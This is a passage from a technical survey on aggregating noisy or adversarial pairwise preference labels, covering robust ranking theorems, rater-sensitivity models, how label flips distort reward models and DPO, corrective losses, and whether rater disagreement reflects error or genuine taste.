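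Datar and colleagues' algorithm has each selected rater compare one item with all of its assigned opponents. For every way of labelling those opponents + or −, it adds up each rater's votes with those signs. If most raters are honest, the honest raters' totals cluster around the median. When more raters fall far from the median than chance would explain, the algorithm removes them for that item. Any bad raters who remain must have voted much like honest ones, which limits the harm they can do.

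The algorithm works for any share of bad raters below one half, but the number of answers per pair must grow as 1/ε², where ε is one minus twice the share of bad raters. With 40% bad raters, ε is 0.2, and the guarantee for the faster version of the algorithm requires more than 4,700 raters per pair for a set of 200 items.

Even then, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for ordinary numbers of items. The bound on the relative error is at least 480 · √(log log n / log n), which is about 254 for 1,000 items, while reporting a score of zero for every item gives a relative error of 1. With the thresholds from the proof, the faster algorithm would behave exactly like Rank Centrality unless there were more than 10²¹ items, so the researchers used looser thresholds in their experiments. With these, the algorithm had about half the error of Rank Centrality against the strategy that hurt it most,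 in which all the bad raters vote according to the same random order.

The impossibility result is more useful in practice. If at least half of the raters are bad, no algorithm can guarantee a good ranking with probability above 1/2. Suppose 50 raters vote according to one set of scores and 50 according to another. The data would look the same whichever group was honest, so no method can be right in both cases. Collecting more answers from these raters would make both sets of scores clearer without showing which is the honest one. Crowd-BT's upside-down solution is a special case of this problem. Gold pairs can settle the question here too, but the theorem assumes that the analyst has none.

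The two limits are consistent because the limit of one half applies to raters and the limit of a quarter applies to pairs. If ten random raters judge each pair and 5% of raters are bad, about 40% of pairs get at least one bad answer. A method that treats all those pairs as corrupted is over the limit of a quarter, while a method that tracks raters is far below the limit of one half.

### Convergence of the sensitivity model

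Unlike these methods, the heterogeneous Thurstone model of Jin and colleagues estimates a separate sensitivity for each rater, and they proved a convergence theorem for it. In each round, their alternating gradient descent reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage, until the error reaches a floor set by the amount of data. For m raters who each give k answers about n items, the paper gives a floor for the squared error of order n² log(mn²) / (mk). With one rater, this matches the best earlier result for the plain Bradley–Terry model.

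The proof relies on the loss being convex in the scores and in the sensitivities separately. If changing one set of parameters has little effect on the gradient with respect to the other, progress on the scores doesn't undo progress on the sensitivities. The analyst needs no prior knowledge of individual raters, but the algorithm has to start close to the true scores and sensitivities. The usual starting point, with every sensitivity at 1, isn't guaranteed to be close enough. If 624 raters have sensitivities that each differ from 1 by 0.5, the Euclidean distance between the starting sensitivities and the true ones is about 12.5, before counting any error in the scores.

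The theorem's conditions also can't be met by this model, because its scale is free: multiplying the scores by a constant and dividing the sensitivities by the same constant leaves its predictions unchanged. An algorithm that starts with scores 10% too large and sensitivities 9% too small therefore won't correct them, and the same is true of smaller errors that offset each other. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the scores and sensitivities to have little influence on each other's gradients, which is impossible when the scale is free. A version of the theorem with the scale fixed would be enough for ranking, since a ranking doesn't depend on the scale. The simulations suggest that such a version may hold, because the errors fell at a steady rate and then levelled off.

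The floor also can't apply to the sensitivities if m grows while k stays fixed. Only a rater's own k answers carry information about that rater's sensitivity, so adding raters improves the scores but leaves each sensitivity about as uncertain as before. (The formula hides this because it treats the curvature of the loss as constant, although the curvature in each sensitivity shrinks as 1/m.)

### Whether modelling unequal raters beats pooling

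Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, compared the sensitivity model with one that gives every rater the same fixed sensitivity. They state that, with enough data, the sensitivity model's estimates of all score differences have strictly lower variance. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Answers are independent, given the scores and sensitivities.
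- The sensitivity model generated the data, and the analyst knows the curve F.
- At least two raters have different sensitivities.
- The number of raters stays fixed while the number of answers grows.
- Standard technical conditions hold, including that the data determine the parameters uniquely.

The argument is that a correct model's maximum-likelihood estimates reach the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest variance a well-behaved unbiased estimator can have in large samples. The equal-rater model is wrong, so its estimates should not do better.

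But that bound applies only to estimators that converge to the true scores, and the paper notes that the equal-rater estimates generally converge to different ones. The two variances are therefore measured around different values, and the theorem as stated can fail. Suppose two items have nearly equal scores, and half of the answers come from raters with γ = 0.75 and half from raters with γ = 0.25. After N answers, an analyst who knows the sensitivities can estimate the gap with a variance of 12.8/N. The equal-rater model with γ = 1 has a variance of 4/N, but it puts the gap at half its true size. Doubling the estimate corrects the gap and raises the variance to 16/N.

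On a common scale, modelling the raters reduces the variance by a fifth in this example. This supports the idea behind the theorem, but not the paper's inequality. A correct model also removes bias. If sharp and dull raters judged different pairs, the equal-rater scores can be wrong by more than a common factor, and collecting more answers will make those scores more precise without correcting them.

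On the reading-difficulty data, Xie and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.340 for pooled Bradley–Terry and 0.375 for the sensitivity model, a modest gain similar to the one Jin and colleagues found. The theorem does not guarantee this gain, because its proof applies to large samples and these data are far from that setting. The sensitivity model estimates more than 1,100 free parameters from 12,728 answers, or about 11 per parameter.

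An analyst who doubts the formula can assume less. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes only that each rater is more likely to order any given pair correctly than incorrectly. Its method works without information about each rater's accuracy or the shape of the noise. It is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the number of raters is well below n²/log n and each rater judges only a few items. But the assumption is stricter than requiring most raters to be honest, because it rules out even one rater who usually reverses the correct order, as well as any rater with different tastes.

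### Errors that more data does not remove

The theorems on reversed answers and sensitivities assume that raters' errors are independent, which is probably the assumption real crowds violate most often. If any two raters' answers on the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 answers is only as precise as the average of nine independent ones, and adding more raters can never make it more precise than the average of ten. Comparing each item with more opponents averages out shared errors that differ from pair to pair, but not a shared liking for longer texts, which favours the longer item every time.

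The guarantee for colluding raters covers shared errors because it allows any pattern of mistakes among fewer than half of the raters. If most raters share a mistake, adding more raters of the same kind can't correct it. Correcting it requires gold pairs, raters who don't share the mistake, or a measurement of the feature that misleads the majority.

All the results so far also assume that one true ranking exists. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) drops that assumption. Each user has their own score for each AI model on each task, and the goal is to rank the AI models by their average score over all users and tasks. Each answer follows the Bradley–Terry model with that user's scores.

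If each user gives only one answer, this ranking can be impossible to recover, even with an unlimited number of users. Suppose one user in five scores model A higher than model B by 5, and the others score B higher by 1. A is ahead by 0.2 on average, but it wins only 41% of comparisons, because even a gap of 5 can't produce more than one win per answer. If everyone instead scored B higher by 0.35, A would also win 41% of comparisons even though B would have the higher average, so single answers can't distinguish the two populations.

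Repeated answers can distinguish the two populations. If each user judges the same pair twice, the two answers agree 68% of the time in the first population and 51% in the second. Aiyer and Shao proved that on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats per user and task are necessary and sufficient, where Δ is now the smallest difference between two models' average scores. Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore only about doubles the number of repeats, but the number of users still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ².

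The number of repeats needed also depends on how the analyst combines them. The obvious method estimates each user's gap, limits it to the possible range and averages the results. The limit biases large gaps toward zero, so this method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Suppose a user picked A in W of d repeats. The usual estimate of the gap, log(W / (d − W)), is infinite if the user always picked A. One of the better methods replaces it with H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. This estimate is always finite, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

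Few preference datasets contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao point out that LM Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Repeats also help only if a rater's answers to the same question are independent. Datar and colleagues instead assume that a rater who sees the same pair again gives the same answer. If that is closer to how people behave, asking again adds no information, and the project would have to measure the strength of each preference in some other way.

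## What label errors do to a reward model when raters are pooled

Repeated answers are also rare in the preference data used to train language models. A typical pair gets one label from one person, and training usually pools these labels regardless of who gave them.

### One reward function for every rater

The practice began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a system attempting a task and asked which was better. They scored each clip by summing the rewards a neural network predicted for each moment, and fitted the network to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because some mistakes remain however far apart the two scores are. This is the guessing model with q = 0.9 for every rater,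 and is equivalent to reversing 5% of the answers.

Later work on language models kept the shared reward function but dropped this allowance for mistakes, relying instead on choosing and supervising the raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) spot-checked the raters' writing, not their labels, and weighted every comparison equally (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

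These three papers and an earlier one, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, reported how often people agreed.

| Study | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and raters, sentiment task | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and raters, summaries | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and raters | 77% |
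| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced none | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and raters | about 63% |

The 2019 figures look worse than they are because those raters chose among four texts, so random clicking would have produced 25% agreement rather than the 50% expected with two.

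Mistakes, close pairs and differences in taste all lower agreement, so an error rate can't be read off this table. If every rater and researcher independently reversed a clear-cut truth equally often, the 72% agreement among Stiennon's raters would imply that they reversed about 17% of labels. The majority of three raters would then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. But flawless raters would produce the same numbers if every pair were so close that the better summary won 83% of the time.

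Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on some raters can predict the choices of others. They split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data, so most of what they had learned also applied to the new raters.

Pooling is still the standard approach. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. The labels now come from AI judges as well as people. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists common datasets, including UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which combines human and AI labels.

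### What a uniform flip rate does to rewards

Suppose errors reverse every label with the same probability ε, whoever the rater and whatever the pair. If an error-free rater would prefer the better response with probability p, Crowd-BT's formula with η = 1 − ε gives the probability that a recorded label favours it:

p̃ = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

*ROPO* (2024) proves that DPO trained on such labels fits p̃ instead of p. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the labels favour the better response 82% of the time, and the fitted gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.

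If ε is below 0.5, p̃ stays on the same side of one half as p, so the better response in each pair still collects most of the labels. But p̃ can never exceed 1 − ε, so no fitted gap between two directly compared responses can exceed

log((1 − ε)/ε)

The limit is 2.94 at ε = 0.05, 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 0.41 at ε = 0.4. Label errors compress wide gaps much more than narrow ones. At ε = 0.1, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.42 and a true gap of 8 becomes 2.19, so a response four times as far below the best one loses only about one and a half times as much reward.

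This matters because the size of the gaps determines how strongly training favors one response over another. In the idealized solution to RLHF, training multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer could make up for the drop from 2.20 to 1.52 by lowering β by 31%. But no value of β can restore the proportions between narrow and wide gaps, so training will discourage disastrous responses too little relative to mediocre ones.

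Checking the reward model against more labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the problem. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model's predicted probabilities closely matched crowdworkers' choices. A model fitted to flipped labels would also pass this test, because the test labels contain the same errors.

But pooling averages out independent errors. The largest reward model in that study agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworker labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy with entirely random labels was 53.2%, so the half-random data kept about 72% of the improvement over entirely random labels.

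Above ε = 0.5, more data makes the reversed order more certain. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two simulated robot-hand datasets, 55% and 60% of human labels contradict the task's programmed reward. The raters may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked, but a method meant to recover the programmed reward from these labels will still learn the wrong thing.

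### Errors that change the order

Even a uniform flip rate can reverse the fitted order of two items that nobody compared directly. Suppose raters compare A only with C, and A is 3 above C. They compare B only with D, which they also compare with C. B is 1.4 above D and D is 1.4 above C, so B is 2.8 above C. With 10% of labels flipped, A's fitted lead over C is 1.83 and B's is 2.11. B now ranks above A because the flips shrink one wide gap more than two narrow ones combined.

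Uneven errors can reverse the order of scores even when the pooled comparisons cover every pair equally. Suppose the true scores are 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. If careful raters compare B with C, and careless raters, who reverse 25% of their answers, handle every comparison involving A, the reward model can rank B above A.

| Pair | Share without errors | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 56% |
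| A over C | 92% | 71% |
| B over C | 88% | 88% |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 127 and B about 132. In a balanced design the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their wins, so it puts B first with a score of 1.40 and A second with 1.33, although a majority prefers A to B. Overall, one label in six is wrong, which is about the rate that Stiennon's agreement figures would imply. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over the three pairs, A would stay first.

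A language model's reward model is rarely trained on the same response many times, so its "items" are the kinds of response it recognizes. For example, if hurried raters label most of the long answers, the reward model learns too little about what makes a long answer good and may score long answers too low relative to short ones.

### Losses that correct for a single flip rate

Write d for the reward model's current gap in favour of the response that the label calls the winner. The plain loss is −log σ(d). Researchers have used at least three losses that take ε into account:

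- Likelihood loss: −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)]
- Conservative loss: −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)
- Robust loss: [−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

The likelihood loss is Crowd-BT with the same accuracy for every rater, and Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 with ε = 0.05. Eric Mitchell proposed the conservative loss for DPO in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed the robust loss in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) so that flips cancel out on average. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. When the loss is averaged over these two cases, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1 times the plain loss on the correct label.

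The table compares the losses at p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The middle columns give the fit with unlimited labels. The last two show how strongly a single label pushes the model toward the recorded winner when the model scores that winner 3 below or 3 above the other response.

| Loss | Fitted probability | Fitted gap | Push if model disagrees | Push if model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
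| Conservative | 0.76 | 1.13 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Robust | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.08 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The conservative loss makes the shrinkage worse, because mixing in the reversed label amounts to flipping the data a second time. But it stops the network from memorizing individual labels, because once the gap in favour of the recorded winner passes log((1 − ε)/ε), the loss pushes the gap back down.

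The robust loss recovers the right gap but has the opposite weakness. Its push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here and 2 at ε = 0.4. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows, so a flexible network could fit every wrong label unless something else restrains it. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming bounded parameters.

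They reject the likelihood loss as biased because its average over label flips differs from the loss on clean labels. This objection seems weak, since the likelihood loss is still minimized at the right gap if ε is correct. Like Crowd-BT, it gives less weight to labels that contradict a wide gap.

The robust loss removes the bias caused by label errors but can't restore the lost information, so it needs more labels than DPO does on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many for a simplified language model whose rewards are weighted sums of features. Suh and colleagues found the same factor for ranking with reversed answers.

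### How well the corrections work

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, chose 10,000 of the remaining pairs for training and reversed 40% of the labels. The table gives the average reward after training. With clean labels, both methods reached 0.99.

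| Loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best with both DPO and a separate reward model. The conservative loss hurt DPO but helped the reward model, perhaps because its protection against memorizing labels outweighed the extra shrinkage in that case. However, the test suits the robust loss unusually well because the errors were uniform and independent, and occurred at a known rate.

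The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data is unknown, so the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found 0.1 worked best. They measured how often a judge model rated the trained model's answer above the one the human rater had chosen. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B improved over the starting model by 51.2% with the robust loss, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with the conservative loss.

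The chosen ε of 0.1 is probably not a good estimate of the error rate. If researchers and crowdworkers had made mistakes independently and at the same rate on clear-cut pairs, the 63% agreement in that project would imply a flip rate of about 25%. In practice, ε seems to be a tuning setting, like a learning rate.

A single error rate cannot correct errors that depend on the rater. In the three-item example, correcting for the true average rate of one in six turns B's 88% share against C into an impossible 107%. The robust loss then puts A at 2.77 and B at 2.90, so the gaps to C are too wide and B is still first. In a balanced design, this correction rescales every item's win count in the same way, so it cannot change the items' order.

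### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Several later papers make the correction more fine-grained. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) applies the robust loss to a version of DPO that scores each segment of a response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the constant ε with a flip probability that depends on the prompt and responses, so confusing pairs can have a higher flip rate than obvious ones.

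Estimating a separate error rate for every pair requires further assumptions. If 70% of labels favour a response, the true preference could be 70% with no errors or 90% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The usual solution is to assume that similar texts should receive similar judgments.

Pan and colleagues rely on that assumption in their SelectiveRM method, which labels responses one at a time as good or bad and matches each label to the model's predictions for similar texts. It leaves the labels that fit worst unmatched, so they don't affect training. In tests with artificially flipped labels from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. A correction with fixed error rates for each class of label cut it only to 0.080. The gains in the finished language model were smaller. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the reward models, scored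 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test with SelectiveRM and 0.727 without it.

SelectiveRM works best when the share of labels it keeps is close to the share that are correct, so its users still have to estimate the overall error rate. Such estimates vary widely. An automatic tool flagged 1.4% of labels as suspect in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in Anthropic's dialogue data and 48% in SHP. The high figures may overstate the errors. In the Anthropic data, the tool checked 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests it judged each response alone. A good answer that narrowly lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.

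Filtering can also discard useful labels, since a label that is right 65% of the time still contains some information. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters' low-confidence labels were less useful than their high-confidence ones but still better to include than to omit, and that leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reported better summaries from a reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels than from one trained only on high-agreement pairs.

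### What datasets record about raters

All of these corrections treat the error rate as a property of the dataset or the text. To estimate a separate rate for each rater, as Crowd-BT does, you need to know which labels came from the same person, and many public datasets don't record this.

| Dataset | Size | Human labels per pair | Rater identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | about 162,000 comparisons | 1 | No |
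| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | 3–5 | No |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Yes, 227 raters |
| PRISM | about 8,000 conversations | 1 | Yes, 1,500 raters |

HelpSteer2 originally published only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual scores. The individual scores show how much the raters disagreed about a pair, but not whether the same rater usually disagreed with the others.

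Without rater identifiers, an analyst can estimate only the raters' average accuracy. Suppose every rater in one large crowd has an accuracy of 0.8, while in another, half the raters have an accuracy of 1 and half have 0.6. If a project assigns raters at random, a label is equally likely to be wrong in either crowd. Collecting five labels on each pair doesn't help if they come from five different people, because each combination of answers has the same probability in both crowds. The crowds differ only in whether the same people keep making the mistakes, and an analyst can't see that without linking each person's labels. The lack of identifiers is particularly unfortunate for the Anthropic data, because Bai and colleagues report that at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of it, which would have been plenty of labels to estimate each one's accuracy.

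MultiPref is much better suited to rater models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. The dataset also records how strong each preference was and how long the rater took. Raters gave about 184 labels each on average, enough to reduce the standard error of η to about 0.06 under the conditions that gave 0.17 for twenty answers.

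But identifiers are not enough if raters judge few of the same items. MultiPref has only about two pairs per prompt, so chains of comparisons can't link most of its responses, and a rater can be checked mainly against the three other people who judged the same pair. PRISM, which recruited people from 75 countries, lacks even that check because its participants rated answers to their own prompts. A rater model must therefore rely on a reward model to carry information from one person's conversations to another's. Training methods that estimate each rater's reliability face the same limits.

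Identifiers also make it possible to check whether raters agree with themselves, which requires no other raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and randomizing the order of presentation. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A consistent rater can still be inaccurate, though, since someone who always misreads the question the same way would pass all these checks.

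## What counts as the truth when preferences are subjective

A rater can be inaccurate only relative to some truth. Most of the models covered so far assume one set of true scores, but a "true preference" can mean at least three different things.

The truth can be an outside fact. The texts in the reading-difficulty data had difficulty levels before anyone compared them, so a rater who marks the easier text as harder is wrong. The truth can also be a summary of a population's preferences, such as the answer that most users prefer or the one with the highest average score. A rater who votes against the majority is then not mistaken, because that vote is part of what the summary describes. Or the truth can be one person's own stable preference. A rater then makes a mistake only by picking an option they would normally reject, and other raters' answers are no evidence about that.

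What an estimated accuracy of 0.6 means therefore depends on the target. If there is a correct answer independent of the raters, it measures skill. If the target is a population summary, it measures how typical the rater's taste is. If the target is the rater's own preference, it should measure how careful the rater is, but agreement with other people can't show that.

### Votes as readings of a correct ranking

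The idea that votes are evidence about a fact goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that majority rule is the best way to find the right decision. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young (1994) illustrates the argument with 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and split 55 to 45 between two options. This split is 1.5^10, or about 58, times more likely if the majority's option is the better one than if the other option is.

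If some voters are known to be better judges than others, the best rule is a weighted majority. A voter who is right with probability p gets weight log(p/(1 − p)), so a voter who is right 90% of the time counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Young gives this formula only for voters who do better than chance. If p is below one half, the weight is negative, and the vote counts against the option the voter chose.

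With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. In one of Condorcet's examples, 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. If every voter orders every pair correctly with the same probability, the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual votes. In this example, that ranking is b, c, a, which agrees with 104 votes, while a, b, c agrees with 100. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with this rule but points out that an option that beats every other by a majority is not always the most likely to be best.

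The Bradley–Terry model also treats votes as noisy readings, but it assumes that mistakes are more common on close pairs. When every pair has the same number of votes, it ranks options by total wins, which are 69 for b, 58 for a and 53 for c. So Condorcet's model of error ranks c second, while Bradley–Terry ranks it last.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which voting rules give the best estimate of the truth under some model of voter error. They required voters to err independently and in the same way. Every rule that awards points for positions in a voter's ranking has such a model. Suppose the chance that a voter puts the truly best option in a given position is proportional to 2 to the power of that position's points. The probability of all the votes is then proportional to 2 to the power of the best option's total points,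 so the option with the most points is the most likely to be best.

Some other common voting rules can't be read as estimating a true answer from votes with independent errors, because they can pick the same winner in two groups of voters and a different one when the groups are merged. An estimate that picks the answer that best explains the votes can't do this, since an answer that best explains each group's votes also best explains the combined votes. But if voters' errors may depend on each other, every voting rule can be read as such an estimate. So a method's having this interpretation is no evidence that there is a truth to estimate.

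Even when a question has an objectively correct answer, people's real errors may not fit the model. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, paid online workers to rank pictures by their number of dots and sliding puzzles by how many moves they were from being solved. In simulations with standard models of error, counting only first choices was the worst way to find the winner. With the real workers' rankings, it compared well with more elaborate methods.

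Conitzer and Sandholm contrast this approach with the view that votes express personal interests and that voting is a search for a good compromise. Young's test for Condorcet's approach is whether people share an objective and disagree only about how to reach it. Central bankers who all want steady growth may pass that test, but people choosing between a long and a short chatbot answer often want different things from the answer.

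### When 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B

Suppose 60% of raters pick answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% pick B with probability 0.9. A then gets 58% of the votes. The table shows the results of three models for this case, with the majority's sensitivity set to 1.

| Model | Majority | Minority | A's lead over B | Predicted votes for A (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
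| Pooled Bradley–Terry | no parameter | no parameter | 0.32 | 58%, 58% |
| Crowd-BT | η = 1 | η = 0 | 2.20 | 90%, 10% |
| Sensitivity model, γ ≥ 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 0 | 2.20 | 90%, 50% |

Crowd-BT fits the data perfectly by treating the minority as reversed raters. Every minority vote for B counts as a vote for A, so collecting more votes from people who prefer B raises the model's confidence that A is better. A sensitivity model that doesn't allow negative γ can't reverse these votes, but it pushes the minority's γ towards 0, so their votes have little or no effect, as happens to reversed raters in BBQ.

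The effect on a trained language model could be large. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 1, idealized RLHF produces A 58% of the time with the pooled scores and 90% of the time with either of the other sets. A small change in the vote can also reverse a large lead. With its usual start, Crowd-BT puts A ahead by 2.20 at 51 to 49 and B ahead by 2.20 at 49 to 51, while the pooled lead only moves from 0.03 to −0.03.

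Crowd-BT is right to reverse the votes of 40% of raters if they were asked which text is harder to read but misread the instructions and picked the easier one. It is wrong to do so if they were asked which answer they liked. The votes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which case applies. Testing the model on new votes from the same raters doesn't help either, because Crowd-BT predicts them perfectly in both cases.

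Most people with minority tastes agree with the majority about some things. Suppose a rater shares the majority's preference on half of the pairs and has the opposite preference on the other half, and again picks the option they prefer with 90% probability. This rater agrees with the consensus on 50% of pairs and gets η = 0.5, the same as someone who clicks at random.

### How much disagreement is error

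Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of chatbot answers on which raters disagreed and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

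"Diverging Preferences" concludes that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, not rater error. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one answer significantly better while others found the other significantly better. Such splits are hard to explain as close calls.

But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the raters. Their list has no category for careless clicking, and the "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's answers that some raters may have missed. If someone clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result would probably be classed as a disagreement about length. The study shows that taste could plausibly explain most disagreements, but it can't show how many of their votes the raters would repeat.

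*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people give the same labels when asked twice. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks, including detecting offensive language and judging sentiment, and labeled them again two weeks later. Workers gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Individual workers' self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few bad workers can't explain the inconsistency.

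These two figures show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. For a question with two answers, let π_k be the probability that rater k gives the first one. If repeated answers are independent,

disagreement between raters = disagreement with oneself + 2 · Var(π_k)

where the variance is across raters. A similar split works for three or more labels. In this study it gives 33.3% = 25.8% + 7.5%, so more than three-quarters of the disagreement would remain if each worker were compared only with themselves. The true share may be higher, since workers who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they were. However, the researchers chose texts that had already divided raters, and none of the tasks asked for preferences between chatbot answers.

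In the 60/40 example, the same calculation gives 48.7% = 18.0% + 30.7%, so lasting differences between raters account for most of the disagreement. If every rater instead picked A 58% of the time, the vote totals would be the same, but raters would contradict their own earlier answers 48.7% of the time rather than 18.0%. We can therefore distinguish two groups with firm preferences from one group of undecided raters by asking each rater the same question more than once.

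In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, that difference could be chance. Participants could also call the answers about equal, so some of the 24 changes may be ties rather than reversals.

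Raters can be more consistent on other questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people were highly self-consistent when scoring how similar two responses were, even after a long delay and with the order reversed.

These findings may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. When two answers differ mainly in length and the rater has no firm view about length, whichever consideration comes to mind first decides the vote. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, and distinguish it from a non-attitude, where the rater has no preference but answers anyway. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.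 These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common either type is in the whole dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a Bradley–Terry model with a single noise parameter for each rater can't distinguish between a non-attitude, a constructed preference and a misunderstood question, which call for different remedies. They also found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave higher harm ratings, so giving inconsistent raters less weight also makes the verdicts stricter. Part of that link may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near the maximum has little room to be inconsistent.

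Another way to separate error from variation is to ask raters to check their labels. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another. Items had an average of 1.50 accepted labels after raters reviewed their own labels, and 1.28 after their peers reviewed them. Checking exposed mistakes, but several items still had more than one defensible answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" for such cases because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right.

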